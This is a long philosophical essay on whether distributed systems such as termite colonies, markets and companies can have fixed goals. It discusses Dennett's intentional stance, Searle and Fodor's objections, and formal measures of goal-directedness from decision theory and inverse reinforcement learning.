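# Whether a distributed system can have a fixed goal

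## The intentional stance and systems without a stated goal

A distributed system is a system of interacting parts, none of which directs all the others. Ant and termite colonies are the usual examples from biology, but markets also qualify, as do many organisations and groups of AI programs that share a task. The system's behaviour is emergent when it arises from the interactions of the parts and no part plans it. People still talk about such systems as if they had purposes, saying that a colony wants a nest, a market looks for a price, or a company is trying to enter a new country. Philosophers disagree about what these sentences claim and whether any of them is literally true. It is also unclear how far anyone can rely on the purpose staying the same, since often nobody wrote it down and no part has the job of keeping it.

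Some termites build mounds several metres high, with air shafts and a chamber for the queen. No worker has a plan of the mound, and the queen gives no building orders. Each worker responds to what is nearby, such as soil, moisture, scents and other termites. Yet when an animal breaks the wall, workers gather at the gap and close it. Saying that the colony wants an intact nest can mean simply that an observer who treats an intact nest as its goal will predict much of what it does next. This modest claim doesn't require the colony to feel a want or contain a plan of the nest. It is a goal attribution, an observer's claim that a system's behaviour is directed at a certain outcome. Such a claim can be false, and a colony that left half its breaches open would be evidence against this one.

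An objective function is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, which some process raises or lowers. For a room that should stay at 20 degrees, the objective function could be (T − 20)², where T is the temperature, and the heating and cooling push the number towards zero. A utility function is an objective function that represents an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A chess player who cares only about the result might assign 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss. Many processes raise or lower an objective function without having preferences. A stone that rolls downhill lowers its gravitational potential energy, mgh (mass times gravitational acceleration times height), but saying that the stone prefers to be low adds no information about it.

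### Three ways to predict a system

Most later work on goal attribution starts from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, that a person playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player works out the state of the machine's components and applies the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but the number of variables would overwhelm any human calculator. From the design stance, the player ignores what the machine consists of and assumes that it will work as its design provides, so that someone who knows the program can follow the instructions and arrive at the move. People use the design stance on an alarm clock whenever they trust it to ring at the hour on the dial without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional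 stance, the player treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asks what such an agent would do. ("Intentional" is a philosophers' term here. It refers to the way beliefs and desires are about something, and has little to do with doing things on purpose.)

Predictions from the higher stances take less work but are riskier. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction also fails if the system is poorly designed, because it relies on the system doing what best serves its own goals.

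In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) broke the intentional strategy into steps. The observer first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then assigns it the beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world. In practice, these are all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special explanation of how it arose. Next, the observer assigns the desires the agent ought to have, starting with basic ones such as survival and food and adding desires for the means to them. Finally, the observer works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires should do, and predicts that it will do it. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as the agent makes mistakes.

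Under the intentional stance, the termite colony "believes" that there is a hole on the east side once some workers have run into it. It "desires" a closed nest, because termites dry out and predators get in without one. Repairs should therefore start soon on the east side. The prediction leaves out which worker will carry which pellet, and Dennett regards this coarseness as a strength. In a typical chess position, the intentional stance rarely picks out one move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

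The steps are circular, because an observer can infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour only by assuming something about its desires, and its desires only by assuming something about its beliefs. In the 1971 paper, Dennett accepts this and bases the inferences on the system's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that it is well designed. His example is a distant planet with things on it that move and multiply but look nothing like people. If natural selection has been at work there, an observer can estimate what the creatures need, infer their goals from those needs, and start predicting their behaviour.

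### The stone, the thermostat and the chess computer

One can apply the same steps to a stone at the top of a slope. Suppose it wants to be at the bottom and believes that the way there is down. This correctly predicts that it will roll. But it stops in the first hollow, where an agent that wanted to reach the bottom would climb out and carry on. One can save the attribution by saying that the stone wants only to go down from wherever it is, never up, but that just restates the mechanics. Dennett has a purer case, the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. He objects that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance added no predictive power.

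The thermostat is harder to dismiss. Dennett is willing to say that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle recalls asking John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", what his thermostat believed. McCarthy listed three beliefs: that it is too hot in here, that it is too cold in here, and that it is just right.

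There are more serious reasons than Searle's joke about McCarthy to think the thermostat is a poor example of a system with a goal. Jonathan Bennett argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that explaining behaviour by goals is justified when it unites behaviours that a mechanical explanation would leave separate. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that all these behaviours share and its other behaviour lacks. What unites them is that the animal is after food. A simple thermostat has one input and one switch, and a short causal explanation covers what it does, so attributing a goal to it would unite little.

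Dennett himself points out that nothing in the device concerns heat. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if connected elsewhere. Strictly, then, it "believes" only that some A is too F or too G. To tie it to warmth, he imagines giving it more connections to the world, such as an eye that can recognise shivering occupants and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and so the number of rival accounts of what its internal states are about. He thinks the difference between this series of thermostats and a human being is enormous, but still one of degree.

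The chess computer ranks high on that scale. Dennett claimed in 1971 that the best programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent could still make some predictions by working out the best move. The opponent might reason that the machine will not take the knight because it can see that this would lose a rook, and it does not want to lose a rook. Unlike saying that the lectern is loyal to its spot, attributing these beliefs and desires to the machine gives the opponent information they had no other practical way to get.

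### Three senses of having a goal

Part of the confusion about colonies and markets comes from conflating three meanings of "has a goal". A system has a stated goal if a designer or founder wrote down an objective for it. It has a represented goal if something inside it stands for the outcome and steers behaviour towards it. It has an attributed goal if an observer can predict what the system does by assuming it has that goal.

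In a well-made machine, the stated goal, the represented goal and the goal that best predicts its behavior are the same, so the difference between them is easy to miss. They can differ in a chess program whose makers want it to win but whose scoring rule only adds up the pieces on the board. Its stated goal is to win, while its represented goal is to have many pieces. An opponent who has lost a few games to it may notice that it takes pawns even when this exposes its king, and will predict its moves best by assuming that its goal is to collect pawns.

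A termite colony has no stated goal. Natural selection favoured colonies that built well, but it left no specification. Whether the colony has a represented goal depends on how strictly one defines representation. Workers are guided by internal states, but these concern the pellet and scent at hand, not the finished mound. One could treat a half-built wall or a scent trail as the colony's external record. Dennett would not object in principle, since he holds that only a feature's role in regulating behaviour can make it a representation. But a scent trail that leads ants to food does not represent the completed nest. The colony does have an attributed goal, and natural selection gives some reason to expect the attribution to predict its behaviour, as on Dennett's distant planet.

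Companies are at the opposite extreme. A company with a charter has a stated goal, and it also has goals represented in its budgets, its contracts and the minds of its directors. These goals may differ. A charter may commit the firm to affordable medicine while the bonus scheme rewards sales, and an outsider may predict the firm's decisions best by assuming that it wants market share. This firm has a goal in all three senses, but a different one in each. Whether its members' joint behaviour makes it a single agent is a separate question about collective agents.

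The case for ascribing a goal is weakest for markets. The people who run an exchange may write down purposes for it, but the buying and selling there has no founder. Each trader represents a goal of his own, and none needs to represent the price at which supply meets demand. An observer can say that the market seeks this price and will sometimes predict correctly that a shortage will push prices up until the shortage ends. But that is only one regularity, and it can be explained fairly briefly by what buyers and sellers do, so the market is closer to the thermostat than to the chess computer. When Dennett writes about Wall Street, he ascribes beliefs and desires to the brokers, not to Wall Street itself.

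For colonies and markets, then, the attributed goal is the only strong candidate, and for companies it may be the one that best fits what they do. It matters a good deal whether an attributed goal is a fact about the system or just a convenience for the observer.

### Real patterns

Dennett's early wording encouraged the second reading. In his 1971 paper, he says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict it. The philosopher Robert Nozick put the difficulty to him with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the particles up. They need neither the design stance nor the intentional stance, and they see people as engineers see thermostats. It seems to follow that human beings have beliefs only from the point of view of less capable observers.

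In *True Believers* Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They can predict each motion of a stockbroker's finger on the telephone dial as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they fail to see that countless other finger motions, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. The intentional description picks out what these alternatives have in common. He concludes that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but not how well it works. This reply suits colonies rather well. If the hundred workers at a breach were replaced with another hundred, the breach would still close, and a record of individual movements would not show that the replacement made no difference.

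Dennett made the idea exact in a later paper, *Real Patterns* (1991). He starts from a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, where runs of ten black and ten white dots form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits, but sending the rule for the bars takes far fewer. He adds noise to some copies, so the sender must give the rule and then the exceptions. He defines a pattern in the data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anybody has found that description.

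Standard information theory shows how the saving shrinks as noise grows. If each dot has an independent probability p of flipping, listing the exceptions takes on average at least 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.01 that is about 73 bits. For p = 0.25 it is about 730, which is still a saving if the rule is short. At p = 0.5 the list takes the full 900 bits and no pattern remains. A goal attribution can therefore be wrong fairly often and still describe a real pattern. This matters for colonies and companies because nobody predicts either without error.

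Dennett's second example is closer to a colony. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. With exactly two it stays as it is, with exactly three it turns on or stays on, and with any other number it turns off or stays off. Yet some configurations behave like objects. The "glider" is a group of five cells whose shape travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell moves. One can in principle build a general-purpose computer from gliders and other such parts, and it could run a chess program. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would fill about 10¹³ cells, on a screen three kilometres wide.

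An observer who knows the rule can predict this Life configuration perfectly from the physical stance, but only by following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Another observer, who realises that it is playing chess, can work out White's best move in their head and predict nearly as well. The system is distributed, since each cell responds only to its neighbours, and the description in terms of goals is true of the whole but not of any cell. However, somebody had to arrange the cells and supply the chess program, so the configuration has a stated goal. The example therefore doesn't show how often such a description fits a system that nobody designed.

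Even crystals and rolling stones have descriptions more compact than the bit map, so this is also a weak requirement. A critic can grant that there is a real pattern in what termites do and still deny that the pattern involves wanting. Even philosophers who use Dennett's idea find it incomplete. Wallace (2024) applies it to physics and the puzzle of how a fluid relates to its particles. He concludes that real patterns supply part of the answer and looks for the rest in mathematical structure. For goals, it is more useful to compare the intentional description with the best description that leaves goals out, and formal measures of goal-directedness try to make that comparison precise.

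### Fodor's demand for something inside

As Dennett presents him, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, rather like sentences in an inner language of thought. On this view, the pattern observers see in behaviour is an imprecise effect of a precise process in the brain. The noisy pictures of bars were made in the same way, by a program that printed perfect bars and then added errors.

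The best argument for this position starts from the fact that a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited variety of new situations and sentences. When engineers try to build systems this flexible, each small addition to the required behaviour can multiply the internal complexity many times over. The brain must therefore limit its complexity with some compact and endlessly extensible scheme of representation, and human language is the only known model of such a scheme. Dennett set out this argument in *True Believers*, where he said he expected some version of it to prove correct for people.

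Dennett denies that a pattern in a system's behaviour has to come from a matching pattern inside the system. To show how one can occur without the other, he made a second set of pictures by a different process. He scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced positions, then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the picture and changed all the dots inside it to the majority colour. Fairly crisp bars emerged, although no step in the process specified their edges. Order can come about, he writes, "as if by a hidden hand", from the combined effect of many small events, and selection can preserve it because it works. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

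The voting dots resemble a termite colony much more than the printing program does. If Fodor's requirement that a goal be represented holds for goals in general, colonies and markets have none, while companies have many written ones. But the argument from flexibility has little force against a colony, whose repertoire is far less open-ended than that of a person who can talk. The argument supports the view that sophisticated agents need representations, without showing that every system needs one to be directed at an outcome. Fodor's view does have a practical advantage, because an investigator can find and inspect a represented goal. The two sets of pictures also differ in detail. The voting process puts edges slightly out of place more often than the printing program does, so pictures can contain evidence of how they were made even when the process is hidden.

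### Searle's as-if goals

Searle objected on different grounds. He divided the features of the world into those that are intrinsic and those that exist only relative to observers. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, a discussion of Searle's theory of technical functions, gives the mass and charge of an electron as examples of intrinsic features. Physical objects considered only as physical objects, by contrast, have no functions. Searle treats intentionality in the same way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the meaning of words derives from the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain. Other talk of mental states does not describe even derived intentionality. Murphy (2014) quotes Searle saying that his thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature and that his carburettor "knows" when to enrich the mixture, which he meant as figures of speech, or as-if intentionality.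 By the same standard, an ant colony only behaves as if it wanted something, though an individual ant may actually want something.

Searle's most serious argument for the distinction is about causes. According to a review of his *Consciousness and Language* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he argues that a causal explanation must cite real features of the world, and information that exists only relative to an observer is not one of them. If the colony's desire for a nest is only a way of describing the colony, it cannot cause the walls to go up.

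In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett responds with the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in a window in New York and then in a window in Tokyo. Changes to what passers-by can understand from the sign will predict the difference in crowds better than changes to its colour or typeface. An experimenter can vary the meaning and watch the effect, as scientists do to establish causes elsewhere, so Dennett sees no ground for calling this pattern causally idle. The example is weaker here because readers of signs have minds by Searle's standard too, and colonies do not, but the same method can be applied to colonies. If breaches in different places bring in different workers but all lead to repair, then "the nest is open" predicts the building better than a list of the workers does, even though the workers do all the physical work.

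Another of Searle's arguments concerns the relation between a whole and its parts. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a person who follows a program for answering questions in Chinese and gives good answers without understanding a word. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for intentionality, and that any mechanism able to produce it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Critics replied that the person is only one component, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and still understand nothing. His critics said that one body might then contain two systems, and neither side persuaded the other. The philosopher Paul Churchland, reviewing *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the *London Review of Books*, traced Searle's criticisms to a supposed gulf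 between mental and physical phenomena. Readers who see no such gulf have less reason to put colonies and people on opposite sides of it.

Research could eventually settle part of the dispute between Fodor and Dennett, because that part is about what is inside a head. Searle, however, could accept every prediction Dennett makes about a colony and still deny that it wants anything, because he thinks wanting requires the right kind of mind. People have to take a side on this to decide whether colonies deserve moral concern, but not to predict what a colony will do next. Whether a colony's goal can change is mostly a question about what it will do.

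### From attribution to permanence

None of these arguments shows that an attributed goal is permanent, because the evidence for the goal is a record of successful past predictions. The method's failures are also easy to miss. Dennett observed in 1971 that when an intentional prediction fails, people first adjust what they think the agent knew or how heavily they think it weighs its various goals, and only later doubt that it is rational. If termites leave a breach open, one observer will say that they have not found it yet, and another will say that the colony now cares more about food. The second observer has reported an apparent goal change, which is a change in the goal he attributes to the colony. So far, the breach in the wall is the only change in the colony that he has evidence for.

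More data may not settle the matter. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both interpretations predict her behavior well over many years, though they sometimes disagree. When either man's prediction is wrong, he attributes the error to noise, and both are equally justified in doing so. Dennett thinks that in some such cases no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true one, even if they disagree about something as grave as whether she will take her own life. Two observers of a company could be in the same position, one convinced that it has changed course and the other that it has had a bad quarter.

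An observer can inspect the scoring rule in the chess computer's program, and if the rule hasn't changed, that is a reason to expect the same goal. A termite colony has no such rule to inspect. The goal attributed to it lasts as long as the workers' responses and their surroundings keep producing the same result, and either can change without any termite deciding to build differently.

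## When a goal attribution tells us something

As Dennett's lectern example showed, an observer who picks the desires after watching the behaviour can always make them fit. Attributing a goal is informative only if some behaviour would count against the attribution, and if it predicts behaviour better than a description without goals. Several researchers have tried to quantify this requirement.

### A utility function for every behaviour

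Coherence arguments, a family of results in decision theory, seem to show that every sensible agent has a utility function. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices don't maximise the expected value of any utility function is following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the fruit he started with. This might suggest that a system too competent to waste resources in this way must have a goal.

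The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, blocks this conclusion with a simple construction. Let a policy be a rule that gives the action a system takes after each possible history h. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Every policy maximises its own U. A cruder function gives 1 to the complete history that actually occurred and 0 to every other history. A constant function is cruder still, since if every outcome is worth 5, every action is optimal. A machine that tosses a coin before each move therefore maximises a constant function, and afterwards we can say it also maximised the function that gives 1 to exactly the moves it made. Neither statement helps anyone predict the next toss. Shah's U has the same defect, though less obviously, because nobody can write it down without already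 knowing the policy.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah and thinks that coherence arguments do imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Even if she is right, an observer still needs a way to find out how far a particular system has moved in that direction, and the mere existence of a utility function doesn't show this.

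McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar result starting from Dennett's theory. They describe a system only by its outward behaviour, as a rule that gives the probabilities of its outputs for any sequence of inputs. An observer then imagines an environment for the system and an event that counts as success. The system is rational in that environment if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. Every system is rational in some imagined environment, and a system is the only optimal one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the proofs. For any deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment in which a single departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. The observer could say, for example,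 that the termite colony believes it must place every pellet exactly where it does to have any chance of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an attribution would rarely if ever be a fruitful explanation, but their framework cannot rank it below a better one.

### Many goals for one behaviour

Even after an observer has excluded these trick functions, the observed behaviour usually fits several sensible goals, a problem called non-identifiability. It has received most attention in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from what an agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the remaining solutions,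 they added criteria such as favouring rewards under which the observed action is much better than the next best one.

Some of the rival solutions are quite natural. Let R(s, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Now choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward with

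R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the sum of discounted rewards along a path, the extra terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no action can change. The new reward therefore ranks policies in the same order as the old one. An ant rewarded only for bringing food home can behave exactly like one that also gets a bonus for each step towards the food and a matching penalty for each step back. Watching the ants forage therefore won't show whether they want to get closer to the food for its own sake or only as a means of bringing food home.

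This derivation assumes that the observer knows what the agent believes about its surroundings. Without that knowledge, there are more candidate goals because of the circularity in Dennett's method: a different belief can make a different goal fit the same behavior. For example, a company that closes half its shops may want to shrink, or it may want to grow and expect customers to move online.

The agent's rationality is also unknown. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treated behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is the procedure that turns rewards into actions, including its mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). If π is a termite colony's habit of closing breaches, it could come from a reward for closed walls and a competent planner. It could equally come from a reward for open walls and a planner that always chooses the worst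 available action, or from no reward and a planner that closes walls regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't eliminate the odd ones. Let K be the length of the shortest program that computes π. Adding a few fixed lines to this program, such as "ignore the reward and do this", gives an odd pair whose length is at most K plus a constant. Every other pair that produces π, including the true one, must contain enough information to compute π, so it cannot be shorter than K by more than a constant. The odd pairs are thus always about as simple as the simplest explanation. To separate goals from irrationality, an observer must assume something about how rational the system is, and cannot get that assumption from watching the system.

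### What a system does and what it is for

Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and cybernetics, proposed to resolve such puzzles with the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. This is sound advice when used as he intended, against people who defend an institution by citing its stated goal even though it constantly fails to achieve that goal.

If a system's goal is defined as any utility function it increases, every effect becomes a purpose. A fire brigade puts out fires, but it also soaks carpets, wears out tyres and holds up traffic. The record of its work contains all these effects, and for each there is a utility function that the brigade increased. To separate the goal from the side effects, we have to ask what the brigade would do if one could occur without the other. If someone relit the fire, the crew would start again, and if the hydrant were dry, they would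 fetch water from a pond. But they wouldn't soak the carpet again if someone dried it, and they would probably use foam if it worked as well as water and left the carpet dry.

The maxim also goes wrong when a system fails. In a very dry summer the brigade may lose most of the buildings it is called to, and Beer's wording would then make burnt-out buildings its purpose. But the brigade still goes where the fires are and changes its methods when they don't work, which suggests that its purpose is to put fires out. An institution's choices can also suggest a less comfortable purpose. If managers discover that a tedious claims procedure saves money by discouraging applicants, and they reject a quicker procedure for that reason, discouraging applicants has become a goal rather than a side effect.

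### Scoring a goal hypothesis

Suppose a mouse comes to ten forks in a maze, each with cheese down one branch. An observer's hypothesis is that it wants the cheese and will choose the right branch with probability 0.9 each time. It does so nine times out of ten. The hypothesis gave this sequence of choices a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, while guessing would have given it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the gain is

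9 ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 − 10 ln 0.5 ≈ −3.25 + 6.93 ≈ 3.7 nats.

The sequence was therefore about 40 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under guessing. With eight correct predictions the gain falls to 1.5 nats, and with seven it becomes a loss of 0.7 nats, so a hypothesis this confident must make at least eight correct predictions to do better than guessing.

By the same arithmetic, the trick functions gain nothing. A function that gives 1 to the observed sequence of turns and 0 to every other "predicts" all ten turns with certainty, which gains 6.93 nats. But each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences has its own such function, and the observer had to see the turns before picking one. Spreading the bets evenly over all 1,024 functions beforehand would have reduced the gain by ln 1,024, which is also 6.93 nats, leaving zero. An observer who started with only four candidate goals loses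 ln 4, about 1.4 nats, and keeps 2.3 of the 3.7. With forty candidates, the loss is about 3.7 nats, which cancels the gain.

A goal hypothesis can predict behavior better than chance without being the best explanation. If the cheese was on the left at nine of the ten forks and the mouse turned left at all ten, the rule "turns left", with the same 0.9 confidence, gains 5.9 nats over chance. The sequence is nine times as probable under this rule as under the goal hypothesis. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by putting the cheese on the right more often.

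### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built this comparison into a general method. A "device" in their terminology is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something one describes by the function it optimises. The observer draws up a collection of possible devices and a collection of possible goals, gives each member a prior weight, and averages the probabilities that the members of each collection assign to the observed actions. Call the two averages M_d and M_g. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

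P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried the method on a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. These combine into 24 situations, which allow about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic devices. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The method averages over all values of ε, so an agent need not be perfect. The scores below are the negative logarithms of M_d and M_g in nats, and lower is better.

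| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can switch, 92.1 if not |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent explanation by odds of more than 900 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon favours it even more, because the route is hard to find and a simple reaction rule would be unlikely to get there. The wall-follower's behaviour can be described in one line, "turn when there is a wall in front". One could also say that it wants to avoid walls, but that isn't among the four goals.

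The path with two destinations matters most for the question of permanence. The method strongly favors the agent description if it allows a small chance of switching goals at each step, but favors the device description if it allows only one goal for the whole path. An observer who assumes that goals never change may therefore conclude that a system has no goal when it had two in succession.

The method classifies the random path as a "device" with a probability of 0.92. But guessing among four moves a hundred times scores 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is better than the score of either collection. The formula only compares the two collections, so a high probability for one doesn't mean that it explains the path.

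Orseau and colleagues also discuss the thermostat, which they treat as a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a much clearer case. It only maps board positions to moves, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

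The outcome depends on which devices the observer admits. If the collection contains every computable device, weighted by the length of its program, it also contains programs that consist of a goal and a general planner. The agent description can then never outperform the device description by more than the length of the planner, however long the observation lasts. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Everything may then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for planning, so the proposal includes a penalty on goals to compensate. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this method can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, because every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some problem. Orseau and colleagues could answer that they compare predictions from goals listed in advance, so a contrived goal that fits matters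 only if the observer gave it weight. This defence works for four balloons, but for an ant colony or a market somebody has to decide which goals to list.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure the goal hypothesis against chance instead. They start with a causal diagram, which for the mouse has three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer proposes a utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Since a mouse can want cheese and be bad at finding it, the method considers every level of success that is possible and, for each, finds the most random policy that achieves it. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which tells one to assume nothing beyond the stated constraint. The score is the predictive gain of whichever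 of these policies fits best:

MEG(π) = max over q of E_π [ Σ ( ln q(D | what D depends on) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, q runs over the maximum-entropy policies, and the sum runs over the decisions D, each with n options. E_π is the average over the behaviour that π produces.

For a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents competence and runs from 0 (random choice) to infinity (perfect choice). If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the same 80 per cent. The average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice. Ten separate choices at 90 per cent, as in the example of the ten forks, score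 3.7 out of a possible 6.9.

This measure gives the constant utility function a score of zero. If every outcome is worth the same, there is only one level of success, and the most random policy that achieves it is pure guessing, so the gain over guessing is zero. Shah's function, by contrast, gives any deterministic policy the maximum score, because the policy is the unique optimum for its own U, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that unique optima receive that score. The mouse example avoids this problem because its utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, not on which way it turns. When the goal is unknown, the observer supplies a class of utility functions and uses the best predictor among them. Enlarging the class can then only raise the score, because the measure, unlike the averages in *Agents and Devices*, does not penalize the number of candidates.

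The measure also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they take the score to reflect how unlikely it is that the performance was an accident. They mention that one could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

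In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They take the probability of getting a policy by optimising a randomly drawn reward function, and divide it by the probability of drawing the same policy at random. In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, they trained a classifier to estimate this ratio. The most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that lead back to the same state. Policies with high ratios tended to avoid such actions, and they reached more of the other states. This method could suit a system whose goal nobody can guess, but it requires choosing how to draw reward functions instead of choosing a goal, and a different choice would give different ratios.

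If the internal workings of a system are known, a goal attribution can be tested on more than its predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) uses partially observable Markov decision processes, which are decision problems in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world and has to act on probabilities. An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine. It is consistent if the belief changes according to Bayes' rule whenever an input changes the machine's internal state, and if the machine always takes the action that is optimal for its assigned belief. The beliefs have to be coherent, but they can be false. In one example, the machine's internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the machine outputs one action while the number is below 0.1188 and another action otherwise. The number can be consistently interpreted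 as the machine's degree of belief that a hidden variable has a certain value. But the test requires exact Bayesian updating and complete knowledge of the machine's inner workings, and biologists don't have such a complete description of a termite colony.

McGregor and colleagues prove a related result for outward behaviour. If a system behaves optimally for some goal in some imagined environment, then after the next input and output it will behave optimally for an updated version of that goal and environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system hasn't yet succeeded. An observer can therefore always describe a perfectly rational system as pursuing the same goal with new beliefs, so being able to describe it this way is no evidence that the goal is fixed.

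### Whether the measures are objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It makes this case mostly through variations on the mouse example.

In one variation the grid contains no cheese. All paths, including random wandering, are then equally good, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that any agent would count as directed at anything beyond its influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score is zero whenever the decisions have no causal influence on the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof but reply that zero is then also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally directed at the missing cheese. That seems harmless, since zero is also the lowest score on the scale. Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the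 mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result depends on whether the modeller thinks the mouse's choice "affects" the utility. The formula gives zero either way, because if every action leads to the same utility, the only maximum-entropy policy is to choose at random.

Part of this objection holds. A mouse that would run to cheese if there were any also scores zero in the empty grid. The score therefore measures the evidence for a goal in a given environment, and an agent with a strong desire can score low if it had no chance to act on it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that could help. It first estimates what an agent can do, then measures how far the agent uses that ability for the task.

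Their point about the grain of description is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A player may want to win a tennis match, or to win it within a certain time. In general, an observer has to distinguish a goal that consists of conditions p₁ to pₙ from one that adds a condition pₙ₊₁. Experiments can help. For example, offering the mouse a block of yellow plastic would show whether it is looking for something yellow. The scoring method also penalises needless detail, because there are more detailed goals than simple ones, and a detailed goal has to improve predictions enough to offset the penalty. But where two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation the observer can arrange, neither remedy applies, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

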